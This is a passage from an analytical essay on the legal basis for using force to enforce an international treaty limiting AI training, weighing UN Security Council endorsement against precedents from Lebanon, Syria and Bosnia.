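A better argument for mentioning force openly is that a clear threat may deter violations, and a written clause lets members add conditions, such as trying other measures first and publishing their reasons. If attacks are going to happen anyway, these conditions could reduce the harm. This argument is strongest between members who have accepted the risk. It is much weaker for an outside state, because Article XII would give its attacker a text to cite and a promise that other members would not retaliate.

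### If the Security Council endorsed the treaty

The UN Security Council could supply the authority that the treaty lacks. It would determine that a threat to the peace exists, order every state to respect the training limits, and authorise force in defined circumstances. States outside the treaty would then have to obey the limits because they are UN members.

In 2007 the Council did something similar for Lebanon. The UN and the Lebanese government had signed an agreement to create a tribunal to try those accused of killing former prime minister Rafik Hariri, but Lebanon's parliament had not approved it. In resolution 1757 the Council used Chapter VII to bring the agreement's terms into force anyway. Five members abstained, and some objected that the Council was overriding Lebanon's constitutional process.

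Endorsement alone would not permit force. In 2013 the Council endorsed a plan by the Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and obliged Syria to carry it out. Under the resolution, the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but this would have required another vote. In 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions.

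The closest precedent for combining a treaty with force is the Bosnian peace agreement of 1995. The parties agreed that NATO-led troops could use force to make them comply with the military terms. In resolution 1031, the UN Security Council noted their consent and authorised the troops to take "all necessary measures" to ensure compliance. If one of the parties had later withdrawn its consent, the operation would still have had the Council's authority.

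| Target of an attack | Treaty alone | Council makes the limits binding | Council also authorises force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member that still consents | Probably lawful within the terms of its consent | No change | Lawful within the authorisation |
| A member that has revoked its consent | Probably unlawful | The state breaches the Charter if it exceeds the limits, but force remains unlawful | Lawful within the authorisation |
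| A state that never joined | Unlawful without a valid claim of self-defence | The state must obey the limits, but force remains unlawful | Lawful within the authorisation |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, contains a nearly identical Article XII. It replaces the two-member council with a fifteen-member one that reserves five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and decides most questions by majority. That would make it harder for one government to block a finding against itself. But a treaty body does not gain the Security Council's powers by copying its membership. The draft also says that it was written by people who are not well versed in international law.

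The Security Council can act quickly when its members agree. In August 1990, it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day the invasion began. The veto is therefore a greater obstacle for a coalition than delay. Even if the United States and China had already concluded the agreement, they would need at least nine votes in total for a resolution, and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom. Those three might ask for seats on the Executive Council in return.

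The sponsors would also have to decide how broad an authorisation to seek. A resolution that permitted force against any future violation would invite the same disputes that arose over Iraq, about who decides whether a breach has occurred and when the authorisation ends. The Council could instead wait for the agreement's technical body to report a violation, then authorise force against a named facility for a fixed period. But the United States and China could each veto a resolution that targeted one of their own facilities.
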